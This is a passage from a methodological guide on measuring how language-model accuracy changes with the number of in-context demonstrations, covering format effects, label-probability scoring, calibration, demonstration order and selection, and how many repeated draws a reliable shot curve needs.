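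So a function can be new to a model but belong to a family the model has learned to handle. The models trained on a narrow range also beat least squares when they had only a few examples, because their training had already roughly narrowed down the answer. Such prior knowledge can explain much of the early part of a shot curve, even for a function that was not in the training data. However, these were small models trained only to fit functions, and a language model must also read the numbers and do the arithmetic.

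Fictional words come closest to ordinary language use and require no unusual skill from the model. But less of the task is new, since the model in the example can already handle colours, cups and English word order and has to learn only four words. Published lists of invented words also end up in training data, so it is safer to generate new ones for each test.

### De Wynter's nine tasks

*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) is a large study that uses formal languages in this way. It tests four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE) on nine tasks. Eight of the tasks are yes/no decisions, such as whether a string contains "abcabb" or whether a list of moves solves a maze. In the ninth, the model must calculate the balance left in a vending machine after a series of payments and purchases.

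De Wynter gave the models 0, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 demonstrations in several prompt styles. One style had demonstrations only. Others added a description of the task, the code behind it, an automatically improved instruction or worked reasoning steps (chain of thought). Another, "word salad", replaced the description with random words. Each task had five test sets, one from the same distribution as the demonstrations and four at increasing distances from it. The main results cover about 1.89 million predictions per model. De Wynter also flipped 5% of the labels, so a model that had learned the true rule would score at most 95% on average.

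Accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations in every prompt style. The fitted slopes make sense only as points per step along the list of shot counts, where each step roughly doubles the number of demonstrations. On that reading, accuracy rose by about 5 points per step on average, with a rise of 8.3 points for demonstrations alone and 3.3 for chain of thought. The spread between models shrank by about 2.6 points per step. In seven of the nine tasks, the best average score came at 50 or 100 demonstrations.

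The next table gives the best scores in per cent, averaged over the models. A few averages leave out a model that could not fit the longest prompts. The classifiers are standard algorithms (a decision tree, nearest neighbours and a small neural network), and the table shows the best score among the three.

| Task | Best ordinary prompt | Best word salad prompt | Best simple classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
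| Find the pattern "abcabb" | 94 | 92 | 87 |
| Check that a path visits every point of a graph once | 89 | 68 | not tested |
| Check a vending machine balance | 81 | 78 | 84 |
| Decide whether the number of zeros is even | 80 | 80 | 95 |
| Check the missing moves in a maze | 77 | 74 | not tested |
| Check the result of stack operations | 73 | 56 | 72 |
| Check a whole maze solution | 63 | 54 | not tested |
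| Check that one half of a string reverses the other | 61 | 51 | 72 |
| Calculate a vending machine balance | 16 | 8 | not tested |

The word salad column best shows what the models got from demonstrations alone, because in eight of the nine tasks the best ordinary prompt also described the task, often by stating the rule. With a nonsense instruction, the models scored within about three points of their best on four tasks, well above the 50% expected from guessing. On three others they scored at or near chance. De Wynter counts seven of the nine tasks as a match because the two scores lie within one standard deviation of each other, but this criterion is loose enough to allow a gap of 21 points on the graph task.

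The models scored very differently on formally similar tasks. A finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory, can both find the pattern and check a maze solution, but the models scored 94% on the pattern task and 63% on the maze task. Reversal and stack operations both need a machine with a stack for memory, and the models' scores on them differed by 12 points.

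Accuracy fell as the test sets got further from the demonstrations, by an average of 0.6 points per step, or two to three points over the whole range. With chain of thought, it fell by 1.4 points per step. For GPT-4o with chain of thought, it fell by 2.7 points per step, or about 11 points in total.

### Does limited generalisation follow?

De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a genuine form of learning but "limited in its ability to learn and generalise to unseen tasks". The uneven scores support the claim of limited ability for these four models, because a model that could learn any simple rule from 100 examples would not score at chance on reversed strings. The argument that the limit applies beyond these models is weaker.

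It relies partly on a strict definition, under which a learner has learned a task only if its error stays low on inputs from any distribution. The simple classifiers also got worse on the distant test sets, except on the even-zeros task, so by this standard they mostly failed to learn too. The average drop in performance was small, but it includes runs that were already near chance and could not fall much further. In several tasks the distant test strings were also much longer. Reversal strings grew from an average of 86 characters to 567, while those in the even-zeros task stayed at about 17. Some of the decline may therefore be due to the length of the inputs rather than their unfamiliarity.

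The vending machine task shows a floor effect when models have to calculate the balance. Even when the prompt listed the prices and explained how to subtract them, the models averaged 16% at best. They could not apply the rule when it was given to them, so the nearly flat curve, which De Wynter takes as a sign of "complete inability to learn the task", does not show whether they could have inferred the rule. Except with chain of thought, the models could write only three tokens, which left no room for intermediate steps.

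The same models scored 81% at checking a proposed balance, which should take the same arithmetic. A decision tree reached 84%, even though decision trees are poor at keeping a running total, so many of the wrong balances could probably be recognised without any addition. Running a simple classifier on an invented task is a good way to find such shortcuts before testing a language model on it.

The classifier scores are hard to interpret as a comparison of learning ability, though, because the classifiers trained on 2,000 examples while the language models saw at most 100. The best single model still beat the best classifier on four of the five tasks where de Wynter tested both.

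Scoring also affects the results, because De Wynter gave zero to any answer that did not follow the required format. With two demonstrations and no description, average scores on some yes/no tasks were around 20%, far below chance, so much of the early rise must come from learning the answer format. Leaving out the invalid answers raises the average for demonstrations alone from 43% to 53%, but most of the rise with shot count remains, since the average slope across prompt styles falls only from 5.4 to 4.7.

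None of the four models is current, and de Wynter excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. De Wynter expects reasoning models to do better but still perform unevenly across tasks, and warns against applying the results to natural language, where prior knowledge can help. The study shows that the four models could learn some simple rules from demonstrations but not others, which does not establish a limit of in-context learning itself.

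### The same examples for prompting and fine-tuning

A fairer comparison gives in-context learning and fine-tuning the same data. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) tested 18 open models with up to 13 billion parameters. They either put strings from a formal language in the prompt, with no instruction, or fine-tuned the model on them. One of their grammars builds long strings of digits by joining short blocks, such as "31" or "123", only in certain orders.

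The test checked whether a model found new valid strings more probable than invalid ones that differed by a single edit, rather than asking the model to label strings. The score is the chance that a random valid string ranks above a random invalid one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. As the number of examples grew, the models got better at predicting both valid and nearly valid strings, so a curve based only on valid strings would have overstated what the models had learned.

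Every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99 when trained on enough examples, such as 512. With up to 32 examples in the prompt, the Qwen and Mistral families averaged 0.78, while Llama-3 averaged 0.59. Newer or larger models were not always better, as Llama-2-7B beat Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B beat the 12-billion-parameter Mistral. Most models scored higher with fine-tuning than with prompting, but a few, including Mistral-7B, scored nearly as well with prompting alone.

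Ghosh and colleagues then changed the grammar one rule at a time and tested the models on the altered languages without further examples. Both methods performed about equally, doing well only on the language with a single changed rule. This suggests that the poor generalisation is not specific to in-context learning. The poor generalisation may not be a failure, since a model that has learned the original grammar exactly should assign low probability to strings that break it.

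The choice of symbols mattered more than the choice of grammar. Ghosh and colleagues wrote the same grammars in digits, in Latin letters and in tokens that the model had barely seen in training. In-context learning was worst with the rare tokens, while fine-tuning was much less affected. Unfamiliar symbols help keep a task out of the training data, but the model may then fail because the symbols are too unfamiliar, not because the rule is too hard. Testing the same rule in two or three alphabets, at least one made of common characters, shows whether this has happened.

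## Keeping the prompt format from passing as learning

An invented task keeps most prior knowledge out of a shot curve, but the demonstrations still show which words count as answers, how long an answer should be, how to lay it out and where to stop. A change in score caused by this information is a format effect. For example, a model asked whether a film review is positive or negative might reply "The reviewer clearly enjoyed it". A person would accept that, but a scoring program that looks for the exact word "positive" would mark it wrong. After one demonstration, the model may reply "positive" and get the point without having become any better at judging reviews.

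### Valid answers and correct answers

Call an answer valid if the scoring program can read it as one of the permitted answers. When invalid answers count as wrong, accuracy splits exactly into two factors:

accuracy = share of answers that are valid × accuracy among the valid answers

The numbers below are made up to illustrate this.

| Demonstrations | Share valid | Accuracy among valid answers | Accuracy |
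|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.420 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.665 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.713 |

Accuracy rises by 29 points between zero and eight demonstrations. If accuracy among valid answers had stayed at 0.70, overall accuracy would still have reached 0.99 × 0.70 = 0.693, so about 27 of the 29 points come from following the format more often and only 2 from better answers. The curve jumps at the first demonstration and then rises slowly, as GPT-3's symbol-removal curve did.

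The equation always holds, but treating accuracy among valid answers as the model's ability assumes that the model would have done about as well on the questions it answered invalidly. Suppose it gives valid one-word answers to easy questions and long, hedged, invalid replies to hard ones. Then the 0.70 at k = 0 overstates the model's ability, because it excludes most of the hard questions. Demonstrations get the model to answer those questions in a valid format, so accuracy among valid answers can stay level or even fall while the model's judgement improves.

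### Following each question

One way to reduce this problem is to compare answers to the same question with and without demonstrations. Long, Wu and colleagues did this in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* (2024), testing four models on up to nine classification datasets with five random demonstrations. They separated answers outside the set of labels, such as "neutral" where only "positive" and "negative" were allowed, from answers that meant a permitted label but took a form the program did not recognise. For each kind, they calculated the format gain by counting the answers that demonstrations changed from invalid to correct, subtracting those changed from correct to invalid, and dividing the difference by the number of questions.

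What remains is the change on questions that had valid answers both times. The table gives it as a percentage of those questions.

| Model | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 13.1 | 10.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 10.3 | 8.0 | 2.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.3 | 6.9 | 0.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 12.5 | 13.4 | −0.9 |

The demonstrations changed many answers, but made them worse almost as often as better. Most of the overall gain came from valid answers replacing invalid ones. Long and colleagues then added the permitted labels to the zero-shot instruction. Except with Llama 2, this worked about as well as the demonstrations, and using both was hardly better than using the expanded instruction alone. The gain from valid answers was evidently large partly because the original zero-shot prompt did not list the labels.

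This method can attribute too much of the gain to format. Suppose a model gives invalid answers to 40 questions at k = 0, but would have got 20 of them right if forced to choose a label. With demonstrations, it answers all 40 validly and gets 36 right. The method counts all 36 as a format gain, although 16 of them come from choosing labels more accurately. The datasets also covered familiar material, such as film reviews and news topics, so the models had little left to learn. The result is good evidence about where gains on ordinary benchmarks come from, but little evidence about whether demonstrations can teach a new mapping.

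### Scoring text and scoring probabilities

The experimenter can find out what the model would have chosen by scoring label probabilities instead of letting it write an answer. The program computes the probability the model assigns to each permitted label as the next piece of text and takes the most probable label, so every answer is valid.

Suppose that, without demonstrations, a model assigns a probability of 3% to "positive", 1% to "negative" and 60% to a reply that begins with "The". Its written answer is probably invalid, but comparing the probabilities of the two labels gives "positive". After one demonstration, "positive" has a probability of 70% and "negative" 20%, so both methods give "positive". On questions like this, the curve for written answers jumps while the curve for label probabilities stays flat. If both curves rise, the demonstrations did more than make the written answers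 valid.

Label probabilities best suit tasks with a short list of possible answers, and many commercial services do not provide them. The usual calculation multiplies the probabilities of a label's tokens, so longer labels tend to score lower. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* uses this calculation with the labels "Entailment" and "Not Entailment", then rescales the results to add up to 1, which does not change their order. Averaging over a label's tokens reduces the penalty for length but can favour long labels whose later tokens are easy to guess.

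A model can also give valid labels without distinguishing between inputs. In the same study, Phi-4-mini gave every input in a three-label dataset the same label when the prompt held one demonstration. Biases towards recent or frequent labels can cause this, and no scoring method removes them.

### Spaces, colons and capitals

The best-known measurements of format effects come from Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They wrote a program that generates plausible prompt layouts differing only in separators, spacing, capitals and the numbering of options. For each task and shot count, every layout used the same demonstrations in the same order.

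Across 53 tasks, each tested with ten prompt layouts, the median gap between the best and worst layout was 7.5 accuracy points. The largest gap was 76 points, for a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters. GPT-3.5, tested on up to 320 layouts, had a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Increasing the number of demonstrations from one to five did not remove the gaps.

Those figures for the open models come from label probabilities. When Sclar and colleagues scored written answers instead, the median gap grew to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. Accuracy also correlated with the share of valid answers, at 0.64 to 0.76 for the Llama 2 models and above 0.93 for the Falcon models, so a bad layout with Falcon usually meant that the model had not given a valid answer.

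But invalid answers cannot be the whole explanation. One task was to sort passages into four types of stereotype. When the label with the highest probability was taken as the model's answer, accuracy was 4.3% with colons after the words "passage" and "answer", and 82.6% without them. Guessing would give about 25%, so the colons must have pushed the model towards wrong labels. Scoring the model's written answers instead reversed the order for what appear to be the same two layouts, with 61.2% accuracy with colons and 33.2% without.

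A layout that suits one model may not suit another. When one layout beat another on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, it also did so on the 13-billion-parameter version only 57% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Using the same layout for every model is therefore not necessarily fair.

### When a better instruction replaces the demonstrations

If demonstrations mostly convey format, a clear instruction should provide much of the same benefit. In their French translation test, Reynolds and McDonell also tried a zero-shot prompt in which a "masterful French translator" flawlessly translates the phrase. It outscored ten demonstrations in the GPT-3 paper's layout by 32.9 to 27.9 on the larger model and 26.5 to 25.1 on the smaller. The plain "French:" and "English:" prompt outscored the ten demonstrations only on the larger model.

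*Dissecting In-Context Learning of Translations in GPTs* (2023) reports a similar result for a later GPT-3 model. Adding a signal to a zero-shot prompt about the kind of output wanted raised English–German translation quality by about five points and made English–Russian translations competitive with few-shot ones.

*The Impact of Demonstrations on Multilingual In-Context Learning* (Zhang, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) reports the broadest test, covering nine datasets and 56 languages. Without demonstrations, chat models often added explanations or opened with phrases such as "Sure! I can help you with that", so the researchers wrote stricter instructions. For questions about a passage, they asked for "a single entity, name, or number, not a sentence".

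They scored these answers with F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer and penalises extra words. If the reference is "Denver" and the model replies "It happened in Denver", the reply contains the whole reference but only a quarter of its words match, so F1 is 0.4. A correct, valid answer can therefore lose more than half its credit, and a count of invalid answers would miss this. The table gives F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, for XQuAD, a set of such questions in 12 languages.

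| Model | No demonstrations, original instruction | Four demonstrations, original instruction | Four demonstrations, strict instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 44.0 | 73.2 | 79.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.3 | 68.2 | 72.2 |
| Llama 2-Chat | 18.8 | 38.9 | 43.8 |

With the original instruction, demonstrations added 29 points for GPT-4 and 23 for GPT-3.5. Zhang and colleagues found that both models did better with the strict instruction and no demonstrations than with the original instruction and four. GPT-4 must therefore have scored above 73.2 without demonstrations, so demonstrations could add at most about 6 points under the strict instruction. The limit for GPT-3.5 is about 4 points, so most of the original gain for both models came from format.

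The effect was weaker elsewhere. Llama 2-Chat still needed demonstrations in most languages, and the strict instruction closed less of the gap on the two classification tasks the researchers tested. In a few cases, such as GPT-3.5 on Igbo sentiment classification, the instruction lowered scores. A good instruction can remove the benefit of demonstrations for some, but not all, models, tasks and languages.

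The study also partly supports the claim that instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions, do worse with demonstrations. Two of these models, BLOOMZ and mT0, got worse in every case, which the researchers attribute to training on a large collection of existing datasets in zero-shot form. The chat models mostly improved. GPT-4's average was higher with four demonstrations than with none on every dataset. GPT-3.5 lost less than a point on two datasets, and Llama 2-Chat fell on one, from 64.6% to 61.1% at recognising paraphrases.

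The scores of the models without instruction tuning fell more often on classification tasks. Llama 2, for example, dropped from 44.3% to 40.5% on a test of logical inference between sentences. But Zhang and colleagues scored these models by label probability and the chat models by their written answers. Only the chat models could gain from learning to give valid answers, so part of the difference between the two groups may come from the scoring.

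### Has format sensitivity shrunk?

Some newer models are still sensitive to prompt format. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changed only the character between demonstrations, trying 30 characters such as commas, hash signs and line breaks. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, the gap between the best and worst character was 16 to 29 points for four open models. GPT-4o ranged from 33.0% with a question mark to 78.6% with an at sign. Its average was 69.3%, so the worst score was far from typical. On a set of school science questions, the open models' gaps were much smaller, at about 2 to 10 points.

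The choice of separator matters especially for shot curves, since a prompt with no demonstrations has nothing to separate. A bad separator lowers only the few-shot scores and can make useful demonstrations look harmful. When sorting bank customers' requests into categories with made-up names, Llama 3.1 8B scored around 20% or 80% depending on whether a space or a line break separated the demonstrations. Adding a line to the prompt that named the separator raised Llama 3.1 70B's average on a set of common-sense questions from 52.2% to 77.8%.

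In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) tested models with five answer formats. Accuracy varied across the formats by an average of 2 points for Qwen 2.5 72B and 76 points for Phi-4. When asked for JSON, a format for structured data, Phi-4 usually put a code-block marker before its answer. The scoring program could read only 2.8% of its JSON answers, and accuracy was 0.7%. A less strict program might have recovered many of the rest. Mehta also limited every reply to 24 tokens, probably too few for the format that asked for reasoning before the answer, so some of the measured sensitivity may be due to the test itself.

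The clearest sign of progress comes from Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*. They added stray spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around zero-shot prompts and recorded the largest drop in accuracy. This drop averaged 0.8 points for GPT-5 and 1.9 for Claude Opus 4.5 across six multiple-choice benchmarks, compared with 5 to 22 for the open models. Typing errors and similar changes to words still lowered the two commercial models' accuracy by 6.5 to 9.3 points, about as much as they did for the open models. Romanou and colleagues conclude that frontier models are about as fragile as smaller ones, which fits their results for misspelled words but not those for stray characters.

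So sensitivity to trivial layout changes has shrunk in some strong models, at least without demonstrations. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review, argues that newer models need fewer carefully chosen examples but are still sensitive to phrasing, the structure of the conversation and the requested output format. The experiments each varied different things, so comparing their ranges cannot show a trend. Their models all date from 2025 or earlier, so anyone testing a current model has to measure that model's sensitivity directly.

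### Demonstrations in a chat

A chat model receives text inside a chat template, a set of fixed markers that show where each message begins and ends and who wrote it. The experimenter can therefore either put all the demonstrations in the same user message as the question, as Su and colleagues did, or present them as past turns, with each input as a user message and each answer as a reply from the model.

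When demonstrations are given as past chat turns, the template's markers separate them, so results about commas and line breaks may not carry over. The earlier replies also show exactly what a complete reply looks like, including where it stops. When the demonstrations are all in a single message, the model may respond to them with a comment or an explanation. Past turns therefore probably convey the answer format more strongly, and performance could rise faster as demonstrations are added even if the model learned no more about the task.

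The two versions can share one zero-shot prompt, because without demonstrations there is nothing to arrange. Their curves therefore start at the same point, and any later gap between them is a format effect. For a fair comparison, the instruction must also be in the same place in both versions. The system message, which comes before the conversation, is a good choice. If the instruction is in the first user turn, each added demonstration moves it further from the question.

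The template affects scoring too. When a prompt ends in "Answer:", a plain text predictor tends to finish the line. In a chat, markers come between that word and the reply, so the model starts a new message and may begin with a full sentence. A program that scores label probabilities has to measure them after those markers and, with a reasoning model, after the reasoning ends. Otherwise it will measure the reasoning model's first guess.

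### Running the test

The instruction should be the same at every shot count, and it must make sense when there are no demonstrations. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* asks a direct question at k = 0 but begins the few-shot version with "Given the above examples as reference", so the wording changes with the number of demonstrations. It also asks for exactly one word, although one of the permitted labels is "Not Entailment". Several of the instructions that Zhang and colleagues published tell the model to answer in the format of "the examples below". If they used these unchanged at k = 0, the model had no examples to follow.

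A safer instruction for the film reviews would be "Decide whether the final review is positive or negative. Reply with one word, positive or negative, and nothing else." It states the task, the labels and the length of the answer, and it works with any number of demonstrations. The zero-shot run is then a fair baseline, and the model has less to learn about the format from the demonstrations.

The rest of the procedure measures whatever format effect remains:

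1. Write several plausible layouts before seeing any scores, and run each of them at every shot count. Five to ten is a reasonable number. Report the average curve, the range and the number of layouts, because the range tends to widen as layouts are added. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from ten to twenty would widen it by at least five points in about 17% of tasks.
2. Do not pick the best layout separately for each shot count. That mixes the effect of the demonstrations with the effect of the search.
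3. Score both written answers and label probabilities where the model allows it. Leave enough room for a full reply, and run a strict and a forgiving program on the same written answers.
4. At each shot count, report the share of invalid answers and the accuracy among valid ones next to the overall accuracy. Read a sample of the invalid answers, since some may be correct answers that the program failed to recognise.

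For the made-up model at the start of this section, step 4 would show invalid answers falling from 40% to 1% and accuracy among valid answers rising from 70% to 72%. If the label-probability curve also stayed nearly flat in every layout, the experimenter could attribute most of the 29-point rise to format. If the curve rose steeply, the demonstrations would have changed which labels the model preferred. That change could come from how the demonstrations pair inputs with answers, or merely from which labels they contain. Long and colleagues found that models learn the answer format even from demonstrations with wrong labels.

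## Choosing and ordering the demonstrations, and how many repeats to run

The experimenter has to pick k demonstrations from a larger pool and order them, and either choice can change the score a lot. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 two film reviews as demonstrations, one negative and one positive. The model classified 88.5% of the test reviews correctly when the negative review came first, but only 51.3%, about chance, when the positive one did.

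Each point on a shot curve should show average accuracy over many possible draws of demonstrations, but running one prompt per shot count gives only one draw per point. If a four-shot prompt scored 70% on the same test reviews, the curve would fall by 18.5 points from one order of the two-shot prompt and rise by 18.7 points from the other. Adding test questions would not help, because every question would follow the same two reviews in the same order.

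### Good and bad orders

Zhao and colleagues also drew ten sets of four reviews and ran each set in all 24 possible orders. Reordering alone could raise the same model's score from 54.3% to 93.4%. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) ran the 24 orders of one set on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with 0.1 billion to 175 billion parameters. Some orders scored over 85%, comparable to models trained on the full dataset, while others scored close to 50%. The largest GPT-3's scores had a standard deviation of 0.6 points on film reviews, but 7.3 points on telling subjective sentences from objective ones.

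An order that works well on one model may work poorly on another. One order scored 88.7% on the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and 51.6% on the 0.8-billion version. Lu and colleagues ranked the 24 orders by accuracy on each model, and the rankings for the 2.7-billion and 175-billion GPT-3 were almost uncorrelated (0.05). Adding demonstrations to the GPT-2 prompts raised average accuracy but did not reliably narrow the spread between orders.

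### Three biases and a correction

The bad prompts in Lu and colleagues' test mostly failed in the same way, by making the model give one label far too often. Zhao and colleagues traced this to three biases:

- *Majority label.* GPT-3 favoured labels that were common in the prompt. With one demonstration, it often just repeated that demonstration's label. They blame this for a fall from 36.0% with no demonstrations to 25.9% with one on DBPedia, a dataset with 14 topics.
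- *Last label.* It favoured labels near the end. After three positive reviews and then a negative one, it called nearly 90% of the test reviews negative.
- *Common words.* It favoured labels that are frequent words. On DBPedia, it answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although the two topics were equally common.

Their correction, contextual calibration, measures the bias by asking the model to label an input with no content. It needs access to label probabilities and works as follows:

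1. Build the prompt as usual, but put "N/A" where the test review would go.
2. Record the probability of each label, rescaled to add up to 1. In their example, "Positive" got 0.618 and "Negative" 0.382, although neither label fits "N/A" better than the other.
3. For each real review, divide each label's probability by its probability for "N/A".
4. Take the label with the larger result.

Suppose a real review gets 0.55 for "Positive" and 0.45 for "Negative". Without calibration, the answer is "Positive". Dividing by the content-free probabilities gives 0.55 / 0.618 = 0.89 for "Positive" and 0.45 / 0.382 = 1.18 for "Negative", so the answer becomes "Negative". Calibration thus moves the cut-off for "Positive" from 0.5 to 0.618. Zhao and colleagues write the general form as Wp + b, where p is the list of label probabilities, b is zero, and W is a diagonal matrix holding 1 divided by each label's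 content-free probability. They averaged the content-free probabilities from three inputs: "N/A", a mask token and an empty string.

Calibration can change whether accuracy rises or falls as demonstrations are added. The table shows the 2.7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on film reviews, in per cent. Zhao and colleagues used the same five random sets of demonstrations for both columns.

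| Demonstrations | Uncalibrated | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.2 | 71.4 |
| 1 | 67.3 | 79.1 |
| 4 | 59.1 | 79.9 |
| 8 | 54.0 | 82.0 |

Before calibration, the model scores slightly lower with eight demonstrations than with none, but after calibration it scores 10.6 points higher with eight. The model's probabilities evidently separated good reviews from bad ones better as k grew, but its bias towards one label kept this improvement from showing in the uncalibrated scores. With only five draws and standard deviations of 4 to 10 points, the smaller changes in either column are weak evidence of a real effect.

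The bias depends on the demonstrations, so the experimenter has to calibrate each prompt separately. Reporting both the calibrated and uncalibrated curves is best, since the uncalibrated one shows what a user of the model would get.

Calibration can also fail. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a task in which the model must judge whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaces both, the two match, which pushes the model towards "entailment", so the correction adds a bias. Lu and colleagues found that calibration raised accuracy considerably, but accuracy still varied widely between orders of the demonstrations. Calibration is a useful check on label bias, but it doesn't replace repeated draws.

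### Ten sets in ten orders

The founding experiments used models that are now about six years old. More recently, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested in *Order Matters* whether the order of demonstrations matters as much as the choice of them. For each task, they drew ten sets of demonstrations, put each set in ten orders, and scored the resulting 100 prompts on the same 500 test questions. They tested 14 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model. The classification prompts held two demonstrations per label, or 8 to 28 in all, and the mathematics prompts held eight.

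To compare different sets "in the same order", they needed a definition of sameness. They sorted every set alphabetically, by label and then by text, and treated an order as a fixed reshuffling of that list, such as "fifth item first, second item next". With a(i, j) as the accuracy of set i in order j, the two measures are:

```
order sensitivity     = average over the 10 sets of
                        [standard deviation of a(i, 1), …, a(i, 10)]
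selection sensitivity = average over the 10 orders of
                        [standard deviation of a(1, j), …, a(10, j)]
```

The table gives both in accuracy points for some of the models, averaged over seven datasets.

| Model | Order | Selection | Selection ÷ order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 2.23 | 2.45 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.19 | 1.55 | 1.30 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.77 | 3.93 | 1.42 |
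| DeepSeek Distill 7B | 2.87 | 2.81 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.57 | 2.62 | 1.67 |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.34 | 1.98 | 0.85 |
| Average of all 15 | 1.97 | 2.25 | 1.14 |

On average, changing the examples had only about 14% more effect than reordering them. The ratio of the two effects averaged 1.46 on the two mathematics datasets and 1.09 on classification.

GPT-5 nano had the lowest ratio of selection sensitivity to order sensitivity. Li and colleagues describe it as the model most sensitive to order, but this is true only relative to its selection sensitivity, as three of the open models had higher order sensitivity. The low ratio also comes mostly from three datasets. On DBPedia, order sensitivity was 6.1 points and selection sensitivity was 4.8, and news topics and competition mathematics showed a similar pattern. On the other four datasets, the two were nearly equal, at around 1 point each.

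Sensitivity varied widely around the averages. Gemma 3 27B had an order sensitivity of 0.5 points on DBPedia and 5.3 on MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark. On DBPedia, Llama 3 8B had an order sensitivity of 8.8 points and a selection sensitivity of 13.2. Larger models were generally a little less sensitive, but model size was not enough to predict these figures.

Li and colleagues then searched for good orders. They tried 128 per task, picked the one that scored best on 1,000 extra labelled questions, and came close to the best test-set score of any of the 128. The best orders did not carry over between tasks. On competition mathematics, nine models averaged 18.8% with the best order for that dataset, 14.8% with an average order, and 14.5% with the order that had worked best on school mathematics. This is unsurprising because the mathematics sets have no labels to sort by, so using "the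 same order" on a new dataset only means applying the same shuffle to an alphabetical list of unrelated problems. Lu and colleagues' comparison is better evidence that orders don't transfer, because they kept the demonstrations fixed and changed only the model.

Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, give a reason to distrust measurements of order sensitivity that use a single set of demonstrations. When they varied the order for Flan-T5, a small open model, on film reviews, the standard deviation was 3.0 points with everything else fixed at one random configuration. It was 0.9 when they repeated this over 20 configurations and averaged. Order mattered little on most of their two-label datasets and more on those with many labels. Li and colleagues also averaged over sets, and their classification tasks had 4 to 14 labels, so the two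 studies are compatible.

Li and colleagues say they lacked the budget and time to test full-size GPT-5 or any Claude model, and all their tasks were in English. Their figures are a reasonable starting point for planning a test, but a current frontier model's spread on a new task could be far smaller or, judging by the variation between datasets, far larger.

### From the spread to the number of repeats

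A fresh run at some shot count draws both a new set and a new order. If the two sources of variation were independent, their variances would add, and one run would have a standard deviation of

√(1.97² + 2.25²) ≈ 3.0 points.

The difference between two such runs, say one at k = 4 and one at k = 8, has a standard deviation of 3.0 × √2, or about 4.2 points. If the extra four demonstrations had no effect, 95% of such differences would fall within about 8 points of zero. Many published differences between neighbouring shot counts are smaller than that. Averaging n independent draws at each shot count divides the range by √n, so ten draws reduce it to about 2.6 points on either side of zero.

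This is a rough upper figure, because the two sensitivities overlap. Some of the variation comes from neither the set alone nor the order alone but from the combination, as when a particular order suits one set and ruins another. Call the variance due to sets S, to orders O and to their interaction I. Then:

```
order sensitivity²        ≈ O + I
selection sensitivity²    ≈ S + I
variance of one fresh run = S + O + I
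```

Adding the first two lines counts the interaction variance, I, twice. If there is no interaction, one run has a standard deviation of 3.0 points. At the other extreme, all the order sensitivity is interaction, so I = 1.97² and the standard deviation is only 2.25 points. The table shows the 95% range for the difference between two points under both assumptions.

| Draws at each shot count | No interaction | Maximum interaction |
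|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±8.3 | ±6.2 |
| 5 | ±3.7 | ±2.8 |
| 10 | ±2.6 | ±2.0 |
| 20 | ±1.9 | ±1.4 |
| 40 | ±1.3 | ±1.0 |

The 3-point figure describes variation on one fixed set of 500 questions. To generalise to new questions, the experimenter also has to allow for the random error from sampling those 500, which has a standard deviation of about 2 points for a single score at 70% accuracy. But every point on the curve uses the same questions, so these errors are correlated. If the questions happen to be easy, the whole curve is too high, and most of the error cancels when the experimenter subtracts one point from another. For this reason, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating differences question by question, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that this pairing can reveal differences several times smaller than an unpaired comparison can.

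The error does not cancel completely, because demonstrations help on some questions more than on others. If the average gain varied between questions with a standard deviation of 0.3 (on a scale where 1 means going from always wrong to always right), 500 questions would leave an uncertainty of about ±2.6 points in the overall gain. Reducing that uncertainty would take more questions, because running more prompts on the same questions would not affect it.

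A small test set also inflates the spread between prompts. Suppose all prompts have the same long-run accuracy, but switching from one to another changes whether the model is right on 10% of questions. Their scores on a 500-question test would have a standard deviation of about 1 point. This is a realistic concern, because *Towards Order Fairness* (2026) found that a large proportion of Llama 3.2 3B's individual results changed across eight random orders of the demonstrations.

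Averages over 15 models are no substitute for a pilot run on the model and task in question. An experimenter who runs ten draws at one middling shot count and finds a standard deviation of s can estimate how many draws each point needs for a 95% range of ±h:

n = 2 × (1.96 × s / h)²

For h = 2 points and s = 3, n is about 18. The no-interaction figures on DBPedia give an n of 2 for Gemma 3 27B and nearly 500 for Llama 3 8B. With a spread as large as Llama's, it makes more sense to look for the cause, such as invalid answers or a strong label bias, than to run 500 prompts. A single run per point gives no value of s, a limitation that *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) also notes for a related kind of benchmark.

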